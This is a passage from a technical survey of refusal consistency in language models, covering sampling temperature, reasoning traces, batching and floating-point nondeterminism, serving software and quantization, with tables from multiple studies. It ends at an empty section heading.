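The headline range of 18–28% comes from the "all 20" column, which mixes the effects of chance and temperature changes and uses four times as many replies as each fixed-temperature column. The fixed-temperature columns better show the effect of chance alone. An operator normally chooses one temperature, so users see only the flips that occur at that temperature. For Qwen 3 8B, the pooled rate is nine percentage points above the highest rate at any single temperature.

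Even in those columns, sampling doesn't cause every flip. The model makes no random draws at temperature 0, so the flips there must come from hardware arithmetic or from the judge. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) likewise found that 1.0–4.3% of refusal verdicts changed between greedy runs. Qwen 3 8B's flip rate at temperature 0 is about two-thirds of its rate at temperature 1.0, so random draws may account for only a modest part of its flips. Llama 3.1 8B's rate, by contrast, more than quadruples from temperature 0 to 1.0.

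A model that refuses more often can be less consistent. Qwen 3 8B refused the most and had the highest pooled flip rate, while Gemma 3 12B refused the least and had the lowest. Higher temperatures also did not always make models more compliant. The rate of full compliance was lowest, at 3.0%, when the temperature was 1.0. Larsen suspects that some replies at that setting were too incoherent to be helpful.

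### Which requests flip

Larsen sorted the requests to Llama 3.1 8B into 12 categories by keyword and used a different judge, Llama 3.1 70B, to label the replies. Instability was concentrated in the copyright category. Of the 112 requests for copyrighted material, 89.3% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 replies had the same label. The share was 22% for the 118 hacking requests and 20% for the 30 on misinformation. None of the 15 self-harm requests was unstable.

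The model complied fully in 45.9% of its replies to copyright requests, close to the even split that produces flips. Larsen suggests that the model lacks a settled standard for whether reproducing copyrighted text is harmful, whereas safety training gives clear guidance on self-harm.

A test with few copyright requests would have found far less instability in this model. Copyright requests make up 13% of the test but about 100 of the roughly 125 unstable requests for this model and judge. Without them, the unstable share would fall from 14.3% to about 3%. The category counts are rough. Adding the unstable hacking and misinformation requests would take the total past 125, probably because some requests fall into two categories.

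A request's wording predicts its stability less well than its subject does. Requests with plainly alarming words such as "bomb" or "kill" were slightly more stable (a correlation of 0.18), and requests with several sentences were slightly less stable (−0.21). Given one stable and one unstable request, a classifier that combined such features could pick out the unstable one 73% of the time. Larsen presents this analysis as exploratory.

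In all four models, requests with higher compliance rates had lower stability scores, with correlations between −0.47 and −0.70. Larsen takes this as a sign that models answer borderline requests inconsistently. But part of the correlation is arithmetic, because when a model refuses most requests every time, any request that gets a few compliant replies must have a lower stability score than the requests it always refuses.

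### How far to trust a single answer

Most safety tests send each request once. To see how misleading that can be, Larsen drew small samples from Llama 3.1 8B's replies and checked how often a sample's majority label matched that of the full set. The full set had five replies at a fixed temperature, or twenty for the pooled figures.

| Replies sampled | Temp. 0 | Temp. 0.3 | Temp. 0.7 | Temp. 1.0 | Temperatures pooled |
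|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% | 92.5% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| 5 | full set | full set | full set | full set | 96.3% |
| 10 | – | – | – | – | 97.8% |

An evaluator needs one reply at temperature 0 and three at 0.3 to exceed 97% agreement with the result from all five replies. At 0.7 and 1.0, three replies are not enough, and only the full set of five reaches that level, because it is being compared with itself. Larsen recommends ten replies when pooling temperatures.

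These agreement figures are somewhat too high, because the sampled replies count toward the majority they are compared with. The same effect inflates the Safety Stability Index. When a model is equally likely to refuse or comply with a request, any one of five replies matches the majority of those five 69% of the time by chance. Five replies per temperature are also too few to show whether six or ten would have been better.

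Agreement of 90.3% at temperature 1.0 means that if the model replies once to each of the 876 requests, about 85 replies will have the minority label. Some of these are refusals where the model usually answers and others are the reverse, so the errors partly cancel and the total refusal rate varies much less. If the draws are independent from one request to the next, the standard deviation of the total between runs is at most about one percentage point. Larsen warns that evaluators using different seeds could reach contradictory conclusions about the same model. This is a real danger for individual requests but a smaller one for the overall rate on a test of this size.

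Jordan's data on commercial models fit this. Jordan asked nine models the same 60 questions in two runs, repeating each question ten times per run. Each question invited a negative opinion about a real institution. Every model's overall compliance rate differed by no more than about two percentage points between runs. Opus 5, for example, complied 29.3% of the time in one run and 27.2% in the other.

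### Newer open models

Howard and colleagues tested seven open models, including several newer ones and one with 27 billion parameters, on 2,650 requests, about half harmful and half benign. For each model, they sampled ten replies to every request it had refused under greedy decoding, then counted the requests that received at least one coherent non-refusal. Three judge models determined by majority vote whether a reply was a refusal.

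| Model | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 1.5 | Temperature 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% |

Larger or newer models were not reliably more consistent. At temperature 1.0, the 27-billion-parameter model had more flips than four of the smaller models, and the middle-sized Gemma 4 model had the most flips in its family. These comparisons are rough because the models used different rules for cutting off improbable tokens.

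The two studies got very different results for Llama 3.1 8B. At temperature 1.0, 23.6% of Larsen's requests flipped within five replies, but only 3.2% of those in the later study by Howard and colleagues flipped within ten. Several differences in method would tend to make Larsen's figure higher. Larsen used three labels instead of two, included many copyright requests and let the model sample from all tokens. Howard and colleagues started only from greedy refusals, which leaves out requests that the model usually answers and sometimes refuses. They also excluded improbable tokens, and for Llama they chose an unusually adaptive method because its default settings produced mostly gibberish at temperatures of 1.5 and above. The two studies don't show how much each difference contributes, so neither figure can be treated as the model's general flip rate.

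Even at temperature 2, far above the usual range, the seven models repeated the refusal they gave under greedy decoding in 91.9% of replies on average. A user who asks once will therefore usually get that same answer, but if ten users send the same request, it is much more likely that some of their answers will conflict.

### Models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model writes intermediate text before its final reply, so the random draw that decides between refusing and answering can occur anywhere in that text. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tried to locate this draw in four open models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. Two of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, were trained to imitate the output of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The other two were Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

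For each of 2,446 harmful and borderline requests, the researchers sampled five reasoning texts at temperature 0.6 and then five final replies from each reasoning text. A judge that did not see the reasoning scored each final reply from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full and specific help. If the reasoning had no influence, replies that share a reasoning text would differ as much as replies that do not.

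The table shows the standard deviation of each request's scores, averaged over requests. A request that gets full help half the time and a refusal otherwise would have a standard deviation of 0.5, and one that gets the same score every time would have a standard deviation of 0.

| Model | Given only the request | Given the request and one reasoning text |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
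| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Holding the reasoning text constant roughly halved the spread in the two DeepSeek models and almost eliminated it in GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-OSS-20B's spread was already low because it refused most of the requests.

Some of the drop comes from the method. The left column uses up to 25 replies per request and the right column only five per reasoning text, and small samples tend to show less spread. For example, if a request gets full help one time in ten and a refusal otherwise, the expected standard deviation is 0.28 with 25 replies and 0.17 with five, a drop of 38%, even if the reasoning has no effect. Qwen3-8B's drop is about that size, so its averages are weak evidence that the reasoning has an effect. With all-or-nothing scores, the difference in sample size alone can produce a drop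 of at most about 60%, so it does not fully explain GPT-OSS-20B's 93% drop.

Results for individual requests are more convincing than the averages. In one case, GPT-OSS-20B was asked which phrases or actions might unintentionally trigger thoughts of self-harm. It helped fully every time with two of the five reasoning texts and refused every time with the other three. This split would be extremely unlikely if the reasoning text made no difference.

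Yamaguchi and colleagues then took 32 requests of this kind for each of two models, cut the reasoning off after each sentence, and had the model write the rest ten times. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first sentence often determined the outcome. For a request about identity theft, the average score over 15 continuations was 0.98 when the reasoning began with an attempt to work out how someone might commit the crime, and 0.00 when it began by noting that someone was asking how to do it. The same two sentences gave averages of 1.00 and 0.13 in the DeepSeek model based on Qwen. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became fixed more gradually as the reasoning went on.

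Reasoning therefore doesn't remove the sensitivity to chance. In these models, much of that sensitivity moves from the first words of the reply to the reasoning text, and in the DeepSeek Llama model often to the first sentence of the reasoning. The study didn't compare these models with versions of them that answer directly, so it doesn't show whether reasoning makes flips more or less common overall. The difference between early and gradual decisions could come from the training method, since OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B to reason about safety policies, but the two models also differ in size.

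### Failure rates under repeated requests

Flip rates measure how many requests are affected, but an operator may care more about how many bad replies to expect. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) borrows from the stress testing of electronics and treats each reply as an independent trial with a fixed probability of failure. If that probability is 1%, an operator whose service receives the request 100,000 times should expect about 1,000 failures.

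Broadwater tested GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B on 90 requests, five from each of 18 risk categories. Each model answered every request 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. A shallower test used only three replies per request at temperature 0 and scored each reply 0, 0.5 or 1. In the shallower test, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3N E4B had nearly equal average scores of 0.989 and 0.978, but with 100 replies per request, their failure rates were 7.8% and 19.5%.

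Broadwater concludes that shallow tests hide large differences in reliability. But the number of replies cannot fully explain the gap between the two tests, because a failure rate, unlike a flip rate, does not tend to rise with more replies. In the 100-reply test, the judge labelled 80.5% of Gemma's replies safe, which earns 1 point, and 14.1% as failing to refuse clearly, which earns half a point. Those shares would give a score of about 0.88 in the shallow test, not 0.978, so the two tests probably graded replies differently.

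The definition of failure matters as much. The broad definition includes gibberish, which made up 6.1% of GPT-OSS-20B's replies and none of Gemma's, and hedged replies that never openly decline. If only harmful replies count, the rates are 1.3% for GPT-OSS-20B and 5.4% for Gemma, a fourfold gap instead of a two-and-a-half-fold one.

A failure rate also differs from a flip rate, since a model that helps with a harmful request every time has a 100% failure rate on that request but never flips. This may be why temperature seems to matter less here than in Larsen's results. Between temperatures 0 and 0.8, average failure rates hardly changed for three of the four models and fell from about 8% to 3% for GPT-OSS-20B. An average can stay level while replies become less predictable, for example if the failure rate rises from 0% to 20% on one request and falls from 100% to 80% on another.

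According to Broadwater, estimates settle after 20 to 50 replies per request. That is enough to measure common failures but not rare ones. If a failure occurs once in a hundred replies, it takes about 300 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

### Leading commercial models

There is less evidence on the largest models. None of the work described here varies the seed and temperature of a current leading commercial model while holding everything else fixed, as Larsen did with small open models. The closest is Jordan's test from August 2026, in which between 1.9% and 15.0% of refused prompts got mixed answers when asked four more times. Those models ran at their providers' default settings, so the figures reflect both sampling and anything else that varied on the providers' side.

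Jordan's percentages cover only the prompts that a model refused the first time, because only those were retested. As a share of all 7,063 benign and controversial prompts, the mixed cases range from 0.1% for GPT-5.6 sol to 2.0% for Haiku 4.5. These figures are minimums, since a model might have refused some of the prompts it first answered if it had been given them again. They are far below Larsen's rates, as expected, because most of the prompts in Jordan's test are ones the models answer without difficulty.

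Chance had also made some of the mixed prompts look more evenly split than they were. In the round used to select them, the models complied in 42.3% of replies, but in a fresh round they complied in only 23.1%.

In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) put 141 protein-design requests to 19 leading models, five times each at temperature 0.7. Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%, so for a biologist the choice of model can matter far more than random sampling. Of the outright refusals from Anthropic's models, 99.8% carried the same "safety policy" code. Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign that the refusals came from a few standard templates rather than case-by-case reasoning. If a separate classifier issues such refusals, the sampling temperature doesn't affect them.

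*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports results for one prompt that asked models to rate the reliability of a pseudo-scientific claim about human populations. GPT-5.1 Chat, accessed through OpenAI's API, refused in 6 of 20 runs and gave a rating in the other 14. In a later round it refused in 3 of 20, a difference that chance could easily produce. Both rounds used temperature 0, which should have prevented random sampling from making the answers differ.

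## Batching and hardware: differences without any random draw

Even at temperature 0, where the software makes no random draw, Larsen's four models had conflicting labels on 4.9% to 12.0% of requests. Some conflicts may come from the judge, but others can arise from how computers add numbers and how servers share hardware among users.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. With three digits, 1,230 + 23.4 comes to 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. Since the computer rounds after each addition, the order of the additions can change the total:

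(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is so small relative to 10²⁰ that rounding removes it. In the second, the two large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains.

The example comes from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an analysis that the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025. Kernels, the programs that run a finished model on a GPU, normally add numbers in a fixed order as long as the batch has the same size and shape. When a GPU repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data 1,000 times, the results are identical to the last bit. Thinking Machines Lab thus showed that the differences don't come mainly from a GPU running many calculations in parallel and adding up the results in whatever order they finish, which was a common explanation at the time.

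The order of addition can change with the batch size. With a large batch, each of the GPU's cores can compute its own sums from start to finish. With a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then adds the partial totals. The two methods round at different points and can end with slightly different scores. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at the time, which a user can neither see nor control. The server would produce identical replies if the same set of requests arrived again in the same way, but a user who repeats one request may get a different reply.

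Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, an open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts, which were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 replies continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

Larger batches don't necessarily cause larger differences. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test in which Qwen3-8B answered one prompt alone and in four kinds of batch. The reply changed only in the batch of eight, from token 58 on, and not in the batches of 32 or 128. Text length matters too. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a small Qwen2.5 model's scores alone and in batches. With texts of 384 tokens, a batch of 16 changed the gap between the top two tokens' scores at 54.3% of positions,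 but a batch of 32 changed it at none. With 512 tokens, no batch size had any effect, so an evaluator who tested only at that length would wrongly conclude that batching doesn't affect the model.

### From a rounding difference to a different word

Most rounding differences have no visible effect, because the highest-scoring token usually leads by a wide margin. Suppose a change of batch size moves every score by at most d. The leading token can lose at most d and the second-highest token can gain at most d, so the two cannot change places if the lead is more than 2d.

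Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, prove a slightly sharper version of this condition and test it on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Changing the batch size from 1 to 50 moved the most affected score by 0.28 points on average and changed the first token of the reply on five questions (1.0%). They also compared running the model in the usual 16-bit formats with a more precise 32-bit reference. Every change of first token occurred among the 39 questions where the top two tokens' scores were less than 0.25 points apart.

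A refusal word that leads by 0.2 points could fall behind another word when the batch size changes, but one that leads by 2 points almost certainly would not. Random sampling affects a much wider range of requests, including many with a 2-point lead.

Batching has a comparatively small effect when sampling is on. In Wu and Xu's test, changing the batch size from 1 to 50 altered the probability of any chosen group of first tokens, such as all the words that open a refusal, by at most 1.1 percentage points on average. Batching therefore matters mainly at temperature 0, where it can change the decision when two options are nearly tied.

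A reply can also change at later tokens. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compared batched replies from five open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters with a fixed reference on mathematics and coding problems. At steps where the reply had matched the reference so far, the next token differed 0.3% to 1.3% of the time. In the four ordinary chat models, the replacement was always among the three highest-scoring candidates. The models' internal records of the text stayed close to the reference until the first different token, then diverged sharply.

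If each token has an independent 0.5% chance of changing, a reply has a 39% chance of changing somewhere in its first 100 tokens but only a 2% chance in its first four. This helps explain why batching changes wording much more often than refusals, because the opening words often determine whether a model refuses. Many refusals also open in the same way, so the most likely token there tends to be much more probable than the alternatives, which probably lowers the chance further.

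Batching and hardware differences may affect reasoning models more, since these models can write many more tokens before the decision to answer or refuse is settled. No batching study described here has tested this for refusals.

### Number formats, GPUs and serving software

The size of the rounding error depends on the number format. Models are commonly run in BF16 or FP16, which are 16-bit formats, while FP32 uses 32 bits. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared all three on Qwen2.5-0.5B by running the same texts alone and in batches of 32.

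| Format | Stored binary digits of precision | Positions where the top token changed, out of 32,640 |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 7 | 320 |
| FP16 | 10 | 45 |
| FP32 | 23 | 0 |

Each additional binary digit halves the rounding step. The step should therefore be 2³ = 8 times as large in BF16 as in FP16, and 2¹³ = 8,192 times as large in FP16 as in FP32. The smallest disturbances the researchers measured had exactly these ratios.

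*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest test of hardware. The test ran four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with greedy decoding in 12 set-ups. These combined two types of NVIDIA GPU (L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 set-ups, in percentage points, on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems.

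| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

With only 30 problems, each answer is worth 3.3 points, so the figures for individual models are rough. The two DeepSeek models, which reason at length, vary the most. On a larger set of mathematics problems, over 90% of the replies from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B diverged at some point under BF16, compared with 2.2% under FP32.

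Yuan and colleagues also show how one reply diverged between two set-ups. In one, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, a lead of about 0.125 points in the underlying scores. In the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. When the researchers varied one factor at a time, token probabilities varied more with four GPUs than with two, more with small batches than with large ones, and slightly more on the A100 than on the L40S. These experiments cover mathematics and code, so they show how hardware can change a reply but don't measure how many refusals it changes.

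The choice of serving software can affect safety more than batching does, although not always because of rounding. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran the same weights in several popular serving programs, with greedy decoding and a batch size of one. On JailbreakBench, a test of resistance to harmful requests, the vulnerability of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B varied by 8.9 percentage points between programs.

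Pape and colleagues looked for the causes of such gaps using mathematics and science questions, not the safety test. The largest effects came from hidden default settings. One program, Ollama, added an extra token at the start of the prompt and penalized the model for repeating words. Removing the penalty raised this model's score on a mathematics test by 11.67 points. Smaller gaps remained after they aligned the settings, so rounding and other differences in the calculation also had some effect. The 8.9 points could come from either source. If a hidden default caused them, the two programs were in effect sending the model different inputs or applying different decoding rules.

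### Three small models and a control group

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) brings together four studies of how batching affects safety behaviour. All four use greedy decoding and compare the same prompt under different serving conditions, so prompt difficulty cannot explain a difference between conditions.

In the initial study, Kadadekar tested two versions of Llama 3.2 and one of Qwen2.5, all chat models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. The safety prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks and questions that test for social bias. Questions on knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness served as a control, to show whether batching affects safety behaviour more than answers in general. Across 31,410 scored results, the safety label changed in 0.51% of cases and the capability label in 0.14%. In a smaller rerun on prompts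 chosen for their sensitivity, the rates were 1.68% and 0.42%.

The main experiment sent requests simultaneously and relied on the server to batch them. Kadadekar therefore also submitted lists of prompts, each as one batch. Safety labels changed in 0.80% of cases, and the results agreed with those from the original method 99.4% of the time, so the flips were not simply a product of how the requests arrived.

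The ratio of more than three to one may overstate how fragile refusals are, because an automatic scorer can mistake a reworded refusal for a change of decision. A hand check of the candidates lowered the estimated flip rate from 0.51% to about 0.16%. The 0.51% figure is therefore more useful for finding unstable prompts than for estimating how often refusals change. The study also tested only three small models from two families, so it could not show whether the pattern was general.

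### Fifteen models

Kadadekar then extended the test to 15 models and 127,224 records. The gap between safety and capability disappeared, with safety labels changing 0.94 times as often as capability labels. The share of safety labels that changed ranged from 0% to 2.39% across models. The average is therefore a poor estimate for any particular model, and the results from the three models in the initial study did not generalize well to the rest.

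Batching turned compliance into refusal 159 times and refusal into compliance 81 times. In the initial study, however, 26 changes were in the unsafe direction and 18 in the safe one. The more common direction seems to depend on which models and prompts a study includes, and neither count supports a general rule that batching makes models less safe.

Kadadekar looked for ways to identify fragile models in advance, but the type of alignment training (the method a developer used to turn the base model into an assistant) did not help. The four types' average flip rates were within 0.28 percentage points of each other, and type explained about 3% of the variation between models. If type had no effect, chance would produce differences at least this large 94% of the time (p = 0.942). However, with 15 models in four groups, the test could easily miss a moderate effect.

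General output instability, the share of replies whose text changes at all under batching, predicted the safety flip rate much better. The correlation was 0.909, which corresponds to about 83% of the variation, though the 95% interval runs from 0.65 to 0.97 because there were so few models.

Part of this correlation is built in. A refusal cannot turn into an answer unless the text changes, so a model whose text never changes has a flip rate of zero. There is also a causal reason to expect the correlation. Batching changes a reply where two tokens have nearly equal scores, and a model with many of these near-ties is likely to have some at the point where it decides whether to refuse. Knowing only the training method tells an operator little about how close those scores are. Output instability is also easy to measure, because a program can compare two texts without a judge. An operator could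 use it to decide which models need a full refusal test.

### Sharing a batch with other people's requests

Kadadekar tested whether it matters which requests share a batch, keeping the batch size at eight. If it did, one customer's harmful requests might affect whether another customer's requests are refused. The experiment compared five mixtures of neighbouring requests in vLLM, which lets new requests join a running batch as others finish. Across 14,250 records, the mixture had no detectable effect on the overall results.

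Neighbouring requests can affect a response indirectly, by changing how much text the GPU processes at once and therefore how it splits its sums. The kernels do not mix the content of one request into another.

However, the study could reliably detect only effects of 4.7 percentage points or more, about nine times the 0.51% flip rate in the three-model study. Kadadekar could also confirm in only 22.1% of cases that requests had shared a batch. If all the others ran separately, a 21-point effect on the requests that shared a batch would have averaged only about 4.7 points across all requests, roughly the smallest effect the study could reliably detect.

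Of the 31 flips, 28 went in the unsafe direction, which gives some reason to investigate further. The imbalance is unlikely to be due to chance, but it rests on very few cases, and the 15-model study found the opposite imbalance.

### Batch-invariant kernels

If changes in the order of addition cause the flips, fixing the order should remove them. A batch-invariant kernel adds the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab switched to such kernels, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. vLLM now offers them as an option, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how a second serving program, SGLang, adopted the approach.

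Kadadekar used the vLLM option to test directly what caused the refusal flips. He reran 55 cases from the three-model study whose label had appeared to change, all on H100 GPUs with the same version of vLLM. With the standard kernels, 22 labels flipped and 25 texts changed. With the batch-invariant kernels, no labels or texts changed. Since the two runs differed only in this setting, the result is strong evidence that the standard kernels caused these 22 flips.

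Of the 55 suspected flips, 22 (40%) happened again on this hardware, but this is not the share of all refusals that batching changes. Kadadekar chose the 55 cases because they had already appeared to flip in a study with over 31,000 scored results. Estimating how often refusals flip in ordinary use would require prompts chosen without regard to whether they flip. The test also covers only three small models and one serving set-up.

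Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, made a similar comparison on 70 prompts that had not been selected for instability. The task was to decide whether documents about blood glucose meters satisfied a given requirement, so the labels are assessments rather than refusals. Suzuki served Gemma 4 31B, a larger model than Kadadekar's, with eight senders submitting prompts at once. With standard kernels, the text again varied much more often than the label, on 58 prompts compared with five. With batch-invariant kernels, neither varied on any prompt.

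Batch-invariant kernels make a decision repeatable but not necessarily correct. Suzuki's outputs still changed with the GPU model, so the kernels guarantee repeatability only within one fixed set-up.

### How much of the variation at temperature 0 this explains

Batching does change whether a model refuses a request, but rarely, and the effect depends on the model. Kadadekar's highest rate for any model, 2.39%, is about half the lowest rate Larsen found at temperature 0. The two rates are not directly comparable because Larsen used different models and prompts, three labels, and five replies per request.

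Because the flips occur at near-ties, most requests will get the same decision at any batch size, while a few can flip repeatedly as the load on the server changes. A low average flip rate therefore doesn't mean that every user can expect a consistent decision.

On commercial services, it is hard to separate batching from sampling, because setting the temperature to 0 may have no effect. Suzuki also sent the document prompts to seven commercial models, each through two services. OpenAI's models and the newer Claude models rejected temperature 0, and Google's accepted the setting but, according to Google's documentation, ignored it. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at temperature 0. Through Anthropic's own service, its label changed on four of the 70 prompts and its text on 31. Through Amazon's service, no label changed and the text changed on two. The difference in labels could be chance, but the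 difference in text is far too large for that, so a model's repeatability can depend on who runs it.

This also makes it hard to interpret GPT-5.1 Chat's 6 refusals in 20 runs at a nominal temperature of 0. The prompt may have been close to a tie, the service may have sampled anyway, or the requests may have reached different hardware, and only the provider could distinguish between these explanations.

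## Compressed versions: same quality, different refusals

Changing the batch size shifts a model's scores only slightly. Quantization, a common way to compress a model, stores the model's numbers at much lower precision, so it usually shifts the scores more, and on every request.

### What quantization rounds

Operators quantize two things, a model's weights and its key-value cache. The weights don't change after training, so the software rounds them once and saves a smaller copy. The key-value cache holds intermediate results that the model has computed for earlier tokens and needs again for each new one. It grows with the length of the text and can take up most of the memory in long conversations. Cache quantization rounds these results while the model runs and doesn't change the weights.

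In the simplest schemes, b bits represent 2^b evenly spaced values, so the distance between neighbouring values is

step = (largest number − smallest number) / (2^b − 1)

Suppose the software stores −0.6, −0.13, 0.25 and 0.8 in 3 bits. The range is 1.4 and there are seven steps, so each step is 0.2 and the numbers come back as −0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.8. If the last number is 6.4 instead, the step grows to 1, and −0.13 and 0.25 both come back as 0, so the outlier has erased the difference between them. Many formats limit this by giving each small group of numbers its own step, so two formats with the same number of bits can introduce very different amounts of error.

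### Why operators treat the copy as the same model

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes three versions of one model with 501 billion parameters. The weights take up 934 GiB in the original 16-bit version, 469 GiB at 8 bits and about 274 GiB at 4 bits. With the longest supported context, the original needs eight GPUs and each compressed version needs four. The 4-bit version also produces six times as much text per GPU at the same speed for each user. Across 22 benchmarks, the average score was 0.03 points higher than the original's at 8 bits and 0.45 points lower at 4 bits.

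Reflection also tested refusals. The original model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests, the 8-bit version 89.7% and the 4-bit version 88.5%. The three versions complied with between 81.5% and 82.1% of harmless requests. Reflection concludes that quantization maintains safety, and the totals support this, but it doesn't report whether the versions refused the same requests. The original and the 4-bit version could differ on as few as 0.4% of the harmful requests, or on as many as 22.6% if they never failed to refuse the same one.

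Developers of compression methods usually rely on benchmark scores alone, which can hide changes in individual answers. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) applied six quantization schemes to chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families. Accuracy on seven tasks stayed within about two percentage points of the 16-bit originals, yet up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They called these changes flips and did not count changes from one wrong answer to another, which would have raised their multiple-choice figures by a further 20–40%.

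Accuracy barely moved because roughly as many answers changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong. On one large benchmark, Llama 2 70B's preferred option led the next by 76 percentage points on average when the model was right and by 43 when it was wrong. The wrong answers therefore changed more easily, and some changed to the correct option.

*One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) compares versions of a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The 8-bit copy scored 49.5% and the original 49.6%, but 5.0% of their answers differed. A copy with about 6 bits per weight scored 49.8% but disagreed with the 8-bit copy on 15.8% of questions.

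In *The Illusion of Equivalency*, Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) prove a bound for compressed models that matches the one from Marx and colleagues. If two versions are each 60% accurate, the share of questions that only one of them answers correctly can be anywhere from 0% to 80%.

Their experiments are harder to interpret. Llama 3.1 8B's score on a set of science questions fell from 81.1% to 64.2% when the model was compressed to 8 bits, then stayed at about that level down to 4 bits. The damage from rounding should grow as bits are removed, so the first drop probably came from another difference between the set-ups.

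### Hidden-danger versions

Kadadekar tested refusals directly in 51 combinations of model and format. Six were baselines, one for each model, and the other 45 were compressed versions to compare with them. In nine compressed versions, the refusal rate fell by at least ten points while text quality fell by no more than two. Kadadekar calls these "hidden-danger" versions. The table shows them and one near case, for which the rule allows quality to fall by up to five points. All changes are in percentage points.

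| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.39 | −12.27 |
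| Mistral 7B (near case) | Q2_K | −2.12 | −11.36 |

AWQ and GPTQ, two methods that use sample text to decide how to round, account for seven of the nine hidden-danger versions, although only 11 of the 45 compressed versions used them. The other 34 used formats from the GGUF family, which is popular for running models on one's own machine, and account for the remaining two. The three losses of more than 50 points come from two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and phi-2. The AWQ and GPTQ versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B lost both quality and refusals, so a quality test would have caught them.

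The milder GGUF formats, from 8 bits down to the 4-bit Q4_K_M, changed each version's refusal rate by at most 2.73 points, as scored by the judge model. AWQ and GPTQ also used 4 bits here, so the number of bits doesn't explain their much larger losses.

The rounding method may explain the differences, but the serving software also differed. Kadadekar ran the GGUF versions in Ollama and the AWQ and GPTQ versions in other programs, and Pape and colleagues found that Ollama's hidden defaults can change a model's results. Llama 3.2 1B's text quality rose by eight points, which compression alone would not normally cause, and this makes it more likely that something besides precision changed.

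The Q3_K_S case is also doubtful. No Q3_K_S version changed by more than 8.18 points in Kadadekar's summary by format, which uses the judge's labels. The 13.64-point loss therefore seems to come from another way of labelling refusals, and under the judge's labels this version would fall below the ten-point threshold.

A hidden-danger version is close enough to the original in text quality to count as a competing model. But one whose refusal rate on harmful requests has fallen by 68 points is far outside any sensible tolerance for refusal errors. That loss is better described as damage the quality test failed to detect than as an arbitrary choice between equally good models.

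### A screen based on refusal wording

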